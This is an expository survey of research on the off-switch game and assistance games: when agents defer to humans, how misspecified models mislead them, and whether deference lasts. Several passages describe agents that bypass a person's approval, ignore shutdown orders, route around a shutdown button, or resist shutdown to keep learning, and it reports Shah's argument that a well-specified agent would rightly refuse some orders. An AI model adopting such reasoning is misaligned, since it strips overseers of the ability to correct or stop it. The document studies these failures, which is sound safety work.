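The agent can do better by running older code immediately and asking only about newer code. Running the older code has an average payoff of 1. When the agent asks, the person can work out that the code is new, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 2.5. The whole plan averages 1.75, which is the best possible, so an agent that aims only at the shared payoff will bypass her half the time.

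This problem goes away if the agent can tell her what it knows. If she knew the type of code, she would approve in the two good cases and refuse in the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the agent can always defer without loss if it can send the person everything it has observed, or if she already knows it.

Partial improvements have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent waits for approval every time if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the agent defers to her less often. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the agent send more messages makes it defer less.

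These plans maximise the person's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that bypasses her to do so may still cause harm if the payoff function captures only part of what she wants. They leave open how often cases like theirs arise outside constructed examples.

In the file example, the request for approval is useful partly because it gives the person information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can happen when the person ignores that information and asking carries a penalty.

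A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this is dangerous. It is worth −840 to her if it is dangerous and 430 if it is safe, so she expects an average gain of 49 and would approve. The robot's sensors show that the shelf bracket is about to give way, but the robot doesn't know how much she cares about safety compared with speed. Asking would lower the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to approve any request, so it takes the item without asking and topples the stack.

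If the robot and the person both understood that it asks only when it has found a danger, she would stop it every time it asked. The robot should then ask whenever the chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grasp exceeds 100/840, or about 12 per cent. In Tong's example that chance is 50 per cent, and asking adds 96 to the average result over all cases. A robot that asked about every grasp would lose this advantage, because she could no longer infer from a question that it had found a danger.

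Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. An agent that could also cancel the action on its own, as in the original off-switch game, would have another way to avoid the accident. Tong also considers repeated rounds in which the operator reacts to a question only from the next round onwards. Asking can still be worthwhile because it teaches her to intervene later, which she would otherwise learn from the accidents.

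### Answers about options that are hard to compare

Both Neth and the original off-switch paper specify the agent's belief directly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive it from data instead. In their game, the person first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these to learn a distribution over her utility function, then carries out a new option, keeps the status quo, or defers. The noise that affects these choices also affects her final decision.

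They obtain four results:

| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person is rational | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | It depends on the size of her mistakes and of its uncertainty |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a fallible person, which agrees with the earlier off-switch results. Benavoli and colleagues also tested this on a learning system by simulating 1,000 utility functions and giving the robot 30 noisy comparisons from each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the full posterior often deferred, and the choice of approximation made little difference to their decisions.

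In the same game, the person never gains by sending a dishonest message, because she and the robot have the same goal. This removes one of Neth's reasons to expect misleading answers, but only for people who know that the robot shares their goals. People can still give wrong answers by mistake or through self-deception.

Some apparent mistakes occur because the person can't tell two options apart. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she declines to choose when the options' values differ by less than a limit σ, and their model subtracts a small penalty for the indecision. In their model, a robot that is certain of her utility has no reason to defer when the difference is smaller than σ, but it loses nothing by deferring when the difference is large enough for her to see.

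In other cases Alice can see the difference between the options but judges them by conflicting criteria. She may want both a quiet hotel and a short walk to her meeting, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If one hotel is quieter and the other closer, neither is better for her overall. When Benavoli and colleagues give the person several utility functions, their four results still hold if one option is better by every criterion. Otherwise the robot has no basis for preferring one move to another. They expect the robot to be more uncertain in general, and so to defer more often, because several functions are harder to learn than one.

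That benefit disappears if the person has to pick one option every time. In a longer paper that builds on this analysis, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the robot. Alice might pick the quiet hotel on Monday and the close one on Tuesday, and a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will attribute the change to error. It then has less reason to defer to her, even about hotels she could compare easily.

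Developers of language models commonly collect preference data by asking people which of two responses is better. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare the options, and fitting several utility functions to their answers.

### Many rounds and many questions

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so an agent that shuts down gives up only the action it proposed. An assistant that expects to work for Alice for years would, by shutting down, also give up everything it might do for her later. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines this with a 100-round game in which the agent has two possible actions.

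Suppose an agent can take two actions, one worse than switching off and one better. It proposes the worse one, and the person, who can only approve or order a shutdown, orders a shutdown. The agent correctly concludes that the action was bad. But it has 99 rounds left and hasn't asked about the other action, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next. It disobeys a correct order from a rational person because the person has no way to indicate whether they are rejecting only that action or want the agent to stop altogether.

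Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which tells the agent to drop the proposal but stay on. A rational person would choose "wait" whenever the agent still had something useful to offer. If she orders a shutdown instead, the agent can conclude that none of its other actions would be worthwhile either, so it has no reason to resist.

The repair assumes that the person knows what else the agent could do, including things it hasn't proposed yet, and that she doesn't make mistakes. Freedman and Gleave give the example of a person who orders a shutdown 10 per cent of the time when the agent's plan is good. If the agent can ask her questions without penalty, it loses nothing by staying on, since she can refuse whatever it proposes next. Any chance that the order was a mistake then gives it a reason to disobey.

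The disobedient agents in Freedman and Gleave's examples still behave fairly cautiously. They pause or ask for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave call this behaviour near-corrigible and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Near-corrigible behaviour may be enough when the person objects to one proposal, but it is less reassuring if she wants to shut the agent down because she no longer trusts it to wait for her approval.

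To reduce the person's mistakes, the agent could ask only about small, simple steps. A commenter on the post objected that people can't judge a step safely if they don't understand where it leads, and gave the example of approving individual bits that an AI sends over the internet. Smaller steps also mean more questions. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate. It would almost never do anything unwanted, but it would demand so much attention that nobody would keep it. An agent that weighs the burden of its questions will therefore sometimes act without asking.

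Benavoli and colleagues show that if a robot would otherwise be indifferent between acting and deferring to a rational person, even a tiny penalty for messages makes it always act. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages. A designer can leave the penalty out of the robot's reward, but the person's time is still limited, and a robot that ignored this would misrepresent what she wants.

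Repetition can also make a question more worthwhile. The assistant whose estimates ranged from −10 to 90 gained only 0.5 by asking Alice about one booking, so asking wasn't worth a burden of 2. But if her taste doesn't change and her answer applies to every later trip to the same hotel, the assistant should ask once it expects more than four trips.

The assistant could also ask the same question several times to reduce the error rate. If Alice is wrong 5 per cent of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. That is below the 1.2 per cent threshold, so an assistant that would have ignored one answer should follow the majority of three. But this gains only 0.2, so three interruptions are not worthwhile if each one loses more than about 0.07. Repeating the question helps if a bad phone line is causing the errors, but if Alice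 is deceiving herself, she will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game in which the person sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only the person's actions. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over many rounds, the pair's average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 per cent) of what the best joint plan would have earned. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable, so even with unlimited rounds, efficient learning can't guarantee the best coordination in every such game. The 63 per cent guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm designed for the purpose.

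### Reading an action as a signal

An agent can sometimes avoid asking by watching the person more closely. Whether her behaviour is informative depends partly on how the agent interprets it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot building a shape from blocks.

Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places a block, then the robot places one. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block −1.

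A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as though she were working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape could start in either place. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under the wide shape. If *b* is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is

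2*b* / (1 + *b*)

When *b* is 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot still aims for the tall shape and puts its block on top. If she starts on top instead, it becomes certain that she wants the tall shape. Whenever *b* is below 1/3, nothing she does can get her the wide shape, and making her more rational doesn't help. For this reason, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term.

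The proposed robot assumes she chooses her move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do better to start on top, since that would make even the simpler robot certain. The new robot therefore concludes from a single block at the side that she wants the wide shape. It becomes certain even if its prior for the wide shape was 1 per cent, and places its block at the side too.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible plan for assistance games in which each goal has its own signalling move and the person loses nothing by using it. The computation is as fast as planning with a known goal. But the proof assumes a perfectly rational person, and she may have to act on extremely small differences between moves. In the block game, her preference for the signalling move shrinks exponentially as the simpler robot she imagines becomes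 more consistent.

The new robot can also mistake an ordinary move for a signal. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and the person isn't thinking about the robot. If she wants the tall shape, she starts at the side half the time, and the robot then wrongly builds the wide one. The pair earns 1.2 on average, compared with 1.6 with the simpler robot. If the person does signal, the pair earns the full 2 with the new robot and still earns 1.6 with the simpler one. At this prior, the new robot does better only if more than half of the people it works with signal to it.

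## Errors the agent's model cannot represent

More evidence about a person usually improves an agent's estimate of what she wants, but it can make the agent more confident in a false explanation of her behaviour if the agent's model leaves out the real one.

Suppose Alice's assistant considers two hypotheses about how she chooses between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. If she prefers luxury, she picks the expensive hotel 80 per cent of the time. If she prefers to save money, she picks it 30 per cent of the time. In fact she picks whichever hotel is nearer to her meeting, and the assistant's model doesn't include distance. The expensive hotel is nearer on 60 per cent of her trips.

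The assistant starts with even odds. Each expensive booking multiplies the odds on luxury by 0.8/0.3, and each cheap one multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. After 100 typical trips, the odds are

(0.8/0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.2/0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 6,200 to 1

Suppose another expensive room is worth 10 to Alice if she prefers luxury and −10 if she prefers to save money. The last column of the table shows how much the assistant expects to gain by asking her before it books.

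| Trips observed | Odds on luxury | Expected gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 79 to 1 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 6,200 to 1 | 0.0016 |

After 100 trips, the assistant has almost no reason to ask Alice. If the expensive hotel is on the far side of town from her next meeting, the assistant will book a room she doesn't want. Chance also affects its conclusions about her preferences. In about a quarter of runs of 100 trips, Alice picks the expensive hotel 56 times or fewer, and the assistant concludes that she more likely prefers saving money. After 1,000 trips, it concludes in nearly every run that she more likely prefers luxury.

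Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general rule. Let *d*(θ) measure how badly hypothesis θ predicts the data, as the average logarithm of the true probability of each observation divided by the probability that θ gives it. Let *d*\* be the lowest value among the hypotheses the agent considers. After *n* observations,

P(θ | data) ≈ P(θ) · e^(−*n*(*d*(θ) − *d*\*))

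In the hotel example, *d* is 0.105 for luxury and 0.192 for saving money. Only the difference between them affects the odds, so the assistant grows confident even though both hypotheses predict badly. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that belief also concentrates around the closest available hypothesis in much larger models. "Closest" refers to how well a hypothesis predicts the data, and a hypothesis can predict fairly well while being wrong about what the person wants.

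An agent can become confident even when neither hypothesis is better. If Alice picked the expensive hotel 56 per cent of the time, both would predict her choices about equally badly. Yet after 100 trips, there would be a roughly even chance that the agent favoured one of them by around 1,000 to 1 or more. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect in a model with two equally bad hypotheses.

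A poor prior usually does less lasting damage than a wrong model of how the data arose. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but that more data generally doesn't correct a wrong model.

### Misreading why people choose

An agent can consider every preference a person might have and still infer the wrong ones if it misunderstands how she makes choices. Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about it but puts it off until the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. So after six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and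 its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A learner that also considers whether she gives too much weight to the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

Good predictions don't rule out such errors. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A more realistic model that gets a few details wrong could easily predict it less accurately.

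*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the result can be even with unlimited data. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste of vegetables, or may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the first case an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream. Standard reward learning doesn't separate the two cases because it assumes that people compare only the rewards within the short sequences of events they see, although people also consider what is likely to follow.

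The example has three situations: an ordinary one with reward 0, a means with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal is worth 20, and an agent that tries to leave the ordinary situation succeeds one time in 15. From the means, it can go straight to the goal and then returns to the ordinary situation. An agent with the true reward function repeats this cycle and earns about 1.1 per step.

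Now suppose the agent learns its reward function from the person's choices, and she correctly anticipates future rewards. With the ordinary situation set at 0, the learned function assigns 16.8 to the means and 18.9 to the goal. The agent can stay at the means indefinitely, whereas going on to the goal leads to another long wait. It therefore stays at the means, which gives the person −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their example, but they expect similar failures wherever goals are hard to revisit and unpleasant means are easy to repeat.

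### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how errors in a robot's model affect its response to orders. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. Each action has features, such as the price and location of a hotel the robot could book, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of those features. She knows the weights, but the robot has to learn them from her orders. Her orders are noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to order actions she values more but doesn't always order the best one.

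They measure two things:

- **Obedience** is the probability that the robot carries out the order.
- **Autonomy advantage** is the expected reward from the robot's action minus the expected reward from the action she ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can't do better for the person than her own orders would. A robot that instead takes the best action under its average estimate of the weights never has a negative advantage if its model is correct. Obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better, and with a correct model that expectation is right on average.

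This robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it gradually learns the weights, and in the limit it follows only optimal orders. Someone who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from the robot's autonomy, but her orders are less informative, so the robot takes longer to learn.

Computing the average estimate can take a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues also consider a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that would make the person's orders most likely. As long as the size of the weights is limited, this robot obeys her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best. The robot that averages may not, because its prior can outweigh a single order. The maximum likelihood robot also chooses the same actions if it misjudges how error-prone she is, because that mistake multiplies all of its estimated weights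 by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

In the simulations, the robot chooses from ten actions, and ten features determine the reward. The researchers draw the weights and features from standard normal distributions and vary how many features the robot's model includes.

| Features in the robot's model | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The correct ten | Falls as the robot learns | Positive, and rises to the maximum |
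| Extra, irrelevant ones | Higher than with the correct model | Positive, and still reaches the maximum |
| Some missing | Lower than it should be | Can be negative |

When a robot's model leaves out features that matter to a person, the person may be better off with a robot that simply obeys. Suppose Alice's assistant scores hotels only on luxury, and she asks for the second most luxurious of three because it is quiet. Depending on the weight it gives luxury, the assistant can rank the most or the least luxurious hotel first, but no weight makes the middle one best. It therefore treats her sensible order as a mistake and books a different hotel.

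### A test for missing features

Orders like Alice's can also reveal that the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey unconditionally for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation). For each order, the robot estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed. If the model has the right features, it should almost always find that it would have, because few orders are bad under every set of weights. If the robot would have disobeyed too often, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

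In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the test can miss a small omission. Except in coincidental cases, if there are ten actions and nine features, each action is best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacked only one of the ten features would pass every time. The test also depends on how the maximum likelihood robot treats a first order, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple check for the robot that averages.

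Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of an error that no number of orders would expose. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as a single action, and the robot always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. The person orders the good action every time during the initial period. The robot's predictions look perfect, so it passes the test and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

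### Carey's sign error

Carey also constructs a game in which the agent is uncertain about what the person wants but still can't be corrected. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Only the person knows θ, and she tells the agent which action to take.

In 10 per cent of systems, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both better than 1, so a faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about θ. In half of the faulty systems θ is 1, so 5 per cent of all cases end in a loss of 50. These losses take 2.5 off the average result, and since no case can gain more than 2, the average is negative. With the best possible orders, it is −1.05.

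Letting the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the agent has started on the risky course doesn't help, because the faulty agent compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on. It may be uncertain about θ, but an order to stop is a mistake under every value it considers.

The result changes if programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that the order takes effect whatever the agent calculates. The person can then order the safe action and shut the agent down if it starts on the risky course instead. Working systems earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of

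0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

This works only if the agent must pass through a state where the button operates. If another route leads to the same outcome, a faulty agent will take it to avoid being stopped, because it expects to gain from the risky action. The loss of 50 then returns in 5 per cent of cases.

Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then working systems shut down as well, and the average falls to 0. The second gives the agent exactly the reward it would have expected if it had continued from the button state. The agent then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its reward even slightly, but it avoids the button if doing so would increase its reward slightly, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else.

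The size of the loss depends on the numbers in the game. With the same payoffs, the average payoff without a hard-coded shutdown would be positive if fewer than about 6 per cent of systems were faulty. But the example shows why the earlier guarantees don't apply. Both the off-switch theorem and Milli and colleagues' result assume that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct, and people are most likely to need a shutdown button when those beliefs are wrong. Carey adds that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate could cause similar failures.

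Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks designers could build this into an assistance game but doesn't construct such a game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a switch in a similar setting as working if the agent ends up off whenever it waits and the person orders it off.

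### Giving the agent more hypotheses

One response to all these examples is to give the agent a richer model. In the hotel example, the designers could add a hypothesis under which Alice picks the expensive hotel 60 per cent of the time. Even with a prior probability of one in a million, this hypothesis would become more probable than the luxury hypothesis after about 125 typical trips. Milli and colleagues likewise conclude that a model with too many features is far better than one with too few.

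A missing hypothesis can be added to the agent's model only if someone thinks of it. Gelman and Shalizi report that however many models they consider in their own work, there are always others they hadn't thought of. They also warn that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is not a simple solution. The agent needs to know how likely the data would be under that hypothesis, and the likelihood it assigns has a large effect on what it believes.

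Suppose the assistant gives a 1 per cent prior to a catch-all hypothesis that Alice chooses as if by coin flip. If she picks the expensive hotel on 60 of 100 trips, the catch-all ends up about 95 times as probable as the hypothesis that she wants luxury, and the assistant has reason to be careful. If she picks it on 70 trips, the luxury hypothesis ends up more than 10,000 times as probable as the catch-all. Her real motive could be distance in both cases, and the catch-all helps in the first only because 60 per cent happens to be closer to a coin flip.

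Designers can also make the agent learn more slowly. Jewson reviews methods that raise the likelihood to a power *w* below 1, so that each observation counts for less. If *w* is 0.1, the assistant's odds on luxury after 100 trips are 2.4 to 1 instead of 6,200 to 1. This gives Alice more chances to correct it, but the odds still reach 6,200 to 1 after 1,000 trips.

Very large models can also fail. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* cites a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford in which a model contains infinitely many hypotheses and the agent never stops placing most of its belief on a bad one, although which one keeps changing. Jewson notes that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

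*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game lets the agent be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If some of her values can't be measured on a common scale, no single utility function can represent them, so adding more candidates won't make the agent's model correct. Benavoli and colleagues' proposal to let the agent attribute several utility functions to her at once addresses this, but the agent's candidates must still include the right criteria.

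### Improving the model of the person

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Hong and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions, their proof constructs a person who differs from the model at exactly those actions. They think such a mismatch is unlikely to happen by accident.

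The encouraging result requires the probability of each choice to depend smoothly on the reward parameters θ, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an option less attractive to the person, raising it further can't make the option attractive again. Writing θ̃ for the estimate, θ\* for the truth and *c* for a constant that measures how strongly the condition holds,

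E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/*c*) · E[KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)]

The right side averages over the situations the person encounters. If the model of her behaviour gets twice as accurate by this measure, the limit on the expected squared error halves.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the learner's model of the players improved, so did its estimate of where they were trying to land.

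These results are a good reason to work on better models of people, but they cover only some errors. They assume that the true reward function is among those the agent considers. They also bound only the error in the reward parameters, and the harm from acting on those parameters can be much greater in an environment that magnifies small differences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a nearby reward function fully explains a person's behaviour, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour would. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about a task, but not someone whose behaviour fits none of the candidate reward functions.

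*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) addresses the stricter question of whether a screening process rules out every catastrophic value function. Its first theorem shows that any nontrivial misspecification lets some of them through. Its second theorem allows more misspecification if people consider more outcomes perfect.

Both the kind and the size of the model's error matter. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated people with different biases. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality impaired the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a person goes toward a small reward because she plans only a few steps ahead and doesn't consider a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the rewards are nearly equal.

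People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer that sees such a person's choices but not how much she enjoys them. If the observer assumes only that her average losses from poor choices shrink to zero, it can learn which option is best for her by copying her latest choice. But they prove that no method can then guarantee learning how much better that option is. An assistant in this position could find Alice's favourite hotel without knowing how much she would dislike the others, so it couldn't work out whether a question was worth her time. Under the stronger assumptions that the person is noisily rational and that her own estimates converge to the truth quickly enough, an observer can recover how much she values each option from how often she picks it.

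Data from current training also cast doubt on the standard model, which treats people as noisily rational. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines the human ratings that developers use to train language models. Typical annotators routinely gave inconsistent scores to similar prompts, with differences of 15 points or more. The standard model can account for this inconsistency if it is random. But the model is misspecified if the wording of a prompt changes people's answers systematically and the model treats those changes as noise.

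### Noticing that nothing fits

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with each other, so an agent needs a separate check to discover that they are all bad. Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. This comparison can reveal a problem with the model before anyone has thought of an alternative.

The check works well on the first hotel example. After 100 trips, the assistant is almost certain that Alice prefers luxury. The luxury hypothesis predicts about 80 expensive bookings, but she has made 60. If the hypothesis were true, a total that low would occur only about four times in a million. An assistant that ran this check would not treat its odds of 6,200 to 1 as a reason to stop asking.

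*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) builds a similar check into a robot's learning. The robot estimates how well each hypothesis explains the person's behaviour, a measure called situational confidence. If the behaviour looks nearly random under every hypothesis, confidence is low for all of them and the robot learns little from that behaviour.

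In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which was in the robot's model, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model left out, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis. But when participants started in a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person was trying to protect the laptop.

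In a second study, 12 people pushed the moving arm to correct it. The method significantly reduced errors when their corrections concerned something outside the robot's model, but made no significant difference otherwise. The robot still didn't learn what they wanted, but it was less likely to learn something false. Bobu and colleagues warn that richer models make misfits harder to detect, because some hypothesis can explain almost any single action. Designers who follow Milli and colleagues' advice to add features will therefore need more varied evidence to find out what is still missing.

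Once an agent has found a weak point in its model, it can ask about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider demonstrations in which the cup passes the laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. Their robot compares how much each feature varies with how much it would expect it to vary if she were attending to it or ignoring it. It then tells her which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose which pairs of movements to ask a person to compare. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, finds that a learner benefits from knowing where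 feedback is biased, because it can concentrate its questions there.

None of these checks can detect a false explanation that predicts the same behaviour as the true one. For example, if Alice's employer picked all her expensive hotels, the checks can't show that a love of luxury is the wrong explanation. Merker and colleagues' robot can ask about the laptop only because a person or a language model has put distance to the laptop on its list of features. If that feature were missing, the person would have to notice the danger herself and stop the robot.

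## Whether deference lasts once the agent has learned all it can

A person can stop an agent only if the agent lets her. In the off-switch game, an uncertain agent lets her stop it because her decision gives it information it lacks. But an agent that works with people for years keeps learning what they want, and eventually it may expect to learn nothing more from them.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference website about AI alignment, argues that reward uncertainty therefore can't be relied on to keep an agent correctable. The argument has five steps:

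1. The agent defers because it believes that people know more than it does about the right objective.
2. This belief makes sense only if people's behaviour depends on what the right objective is.
3. The agent can therefore learn the objective by observing people, and their advantage shrinks as it learns.
4. Once the agent expects no further evidence, it averages over whatever doubt remains and acts as if it had a fixed objective.
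5. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can act later on what it will have learned.

### Paperclips, staples and a missing option

The article starts with a case in which deference works. An agent thinks people want one of three things, each with probability 1/3, and no single outcome is close to the best for all three. It starts to pursue the first, and its programmers head for the shutdown button. The agent concludes that the first was wrong, which leaves two candidates, U₂ and U₃, with equal odds. It could gamble on one of them, settle for the best compromise *m*, or shut down and let people pursue what they want without it. Let *v*₂ be what people would achieve if U₂ were right, and *v*₃ what they would achieve if U₃ were right. The agent prefers shutting down to the compromise if

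½U₂(*m*) + ½U₃(*m*) < ½U₂(*v*₂) + ½U₃(*v*₃)

People can be much less capable than the agent and still meet this condition, because they know what to aim for and the agent has to hedge.

The condition fails when hedging works well. If the agent is unsure whether people want paperclips or staples, it can fill half the universe with each. According to Arbital, this should do better on average than anything people would plausibly do.

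Suppose the agent can make 100 items and people can make 30 (both numbers are invented), and only items of the right kind have any value. The table shows what the agent expects from each option when all candidates are equally likely.

| Agent's option | Two candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an equal mix | 50 | 10 |
| Shuts down, and people make the right item | 30 | 30 |
| Stays on, learns which item is right, then makes it | 100 | 100 |

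With two candidates, the mix is better than shutting down, but with ten it is worth only 10, so the agent would rather shut down than hedge. The last option is the best in both columns, though, so adding candidates doesn't necessarily favour deference, even though a realistic agent would consider far more than ten. If the agent expected only a 40 per cent chance of picking the right item in the end, staying on would still be worth 40.

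The off-switch game leaves this option out, although its designers acknowledged that an agent might disable its switch and learn first. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme version, in which a sufficiently advanced agent takes its programmers apart to learn everything about them at the molecular level.

### Doubt that nothing can resolve

A designer might try to preserve the agent's doubt by making it believe that it can never find out which candidate objective is right, but this conflicts with the reasons for deferring. If people's behaviour carries no information about the right objective, the agent has no reason to think they will pursue that objective after it shuts down. Their behaviour might also be uninformative because they do things that are good under every candidate, in which case the agent can probably do those things better.

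If no evidence can resolve the agent's doubt about what people want, it maximises expected value across the possibilities, like the assistant that couldn't reach Alice. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent chance that people want paperclips and a 30 per cent chance that they want staples. It behaves as if its designers had told it that a paperclip is worth 0.7 and a staple 0.3. It makes 100 paperclips, for an expected value of 70, because an even mix would be worth only 50. An order to stop doesn't change these numbers if the agent believes that nothing people do is evidence of what they want.

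The agent may resist long before it reaches this point. In the table, it gets the 100 only if it is still running when it finds the answer, so it has a reason to protect itself while the odds are still even. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its learning rule, since a different rule could lead it to a different objective. Arbital grants that a small disagreement may cause no conflict, for instance if the agent has only a limited task or would lose more by fighting than it could gain.

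### Waiting a thousand years for one bit

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that an agent in an assistance game may refuse to shut down, and thinks this is fine if the agent is well specified. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who want the best for the toddler won't kill themselves. Likewise, an agent that understood what people wanted would be right to refuse some orders.

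Shah is also not troubled that the agent effectively ends up with a fixed objective. People distrust fixed objectives because they expect designers to leave things out. A well-specified agent has the true reward function among its candidates and a correct model of how people behave. It would stop learning only when more information was no longer worth the delay, and a superintelligent agent could tolerate a very long delay.

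Suppose such an agent has a billion years in which to act, and each year is worth the same. A wait of 1,000 years gives up a millionth of the total. Suppose the wait would teach the agent one bit about the reward function, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and that this has probability *p* of doubling the value of everything the agent does afterwards. Waiting is worthwhile if

(10⁹ − 10³) · (1 + *p*) > 10⁹

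so *p* only has to exceed about one in a million. Shah adds that avoiding an existential catastrophe would be a huge gain in utility, so the agent would have every reason to find out whether its plan might cause one.

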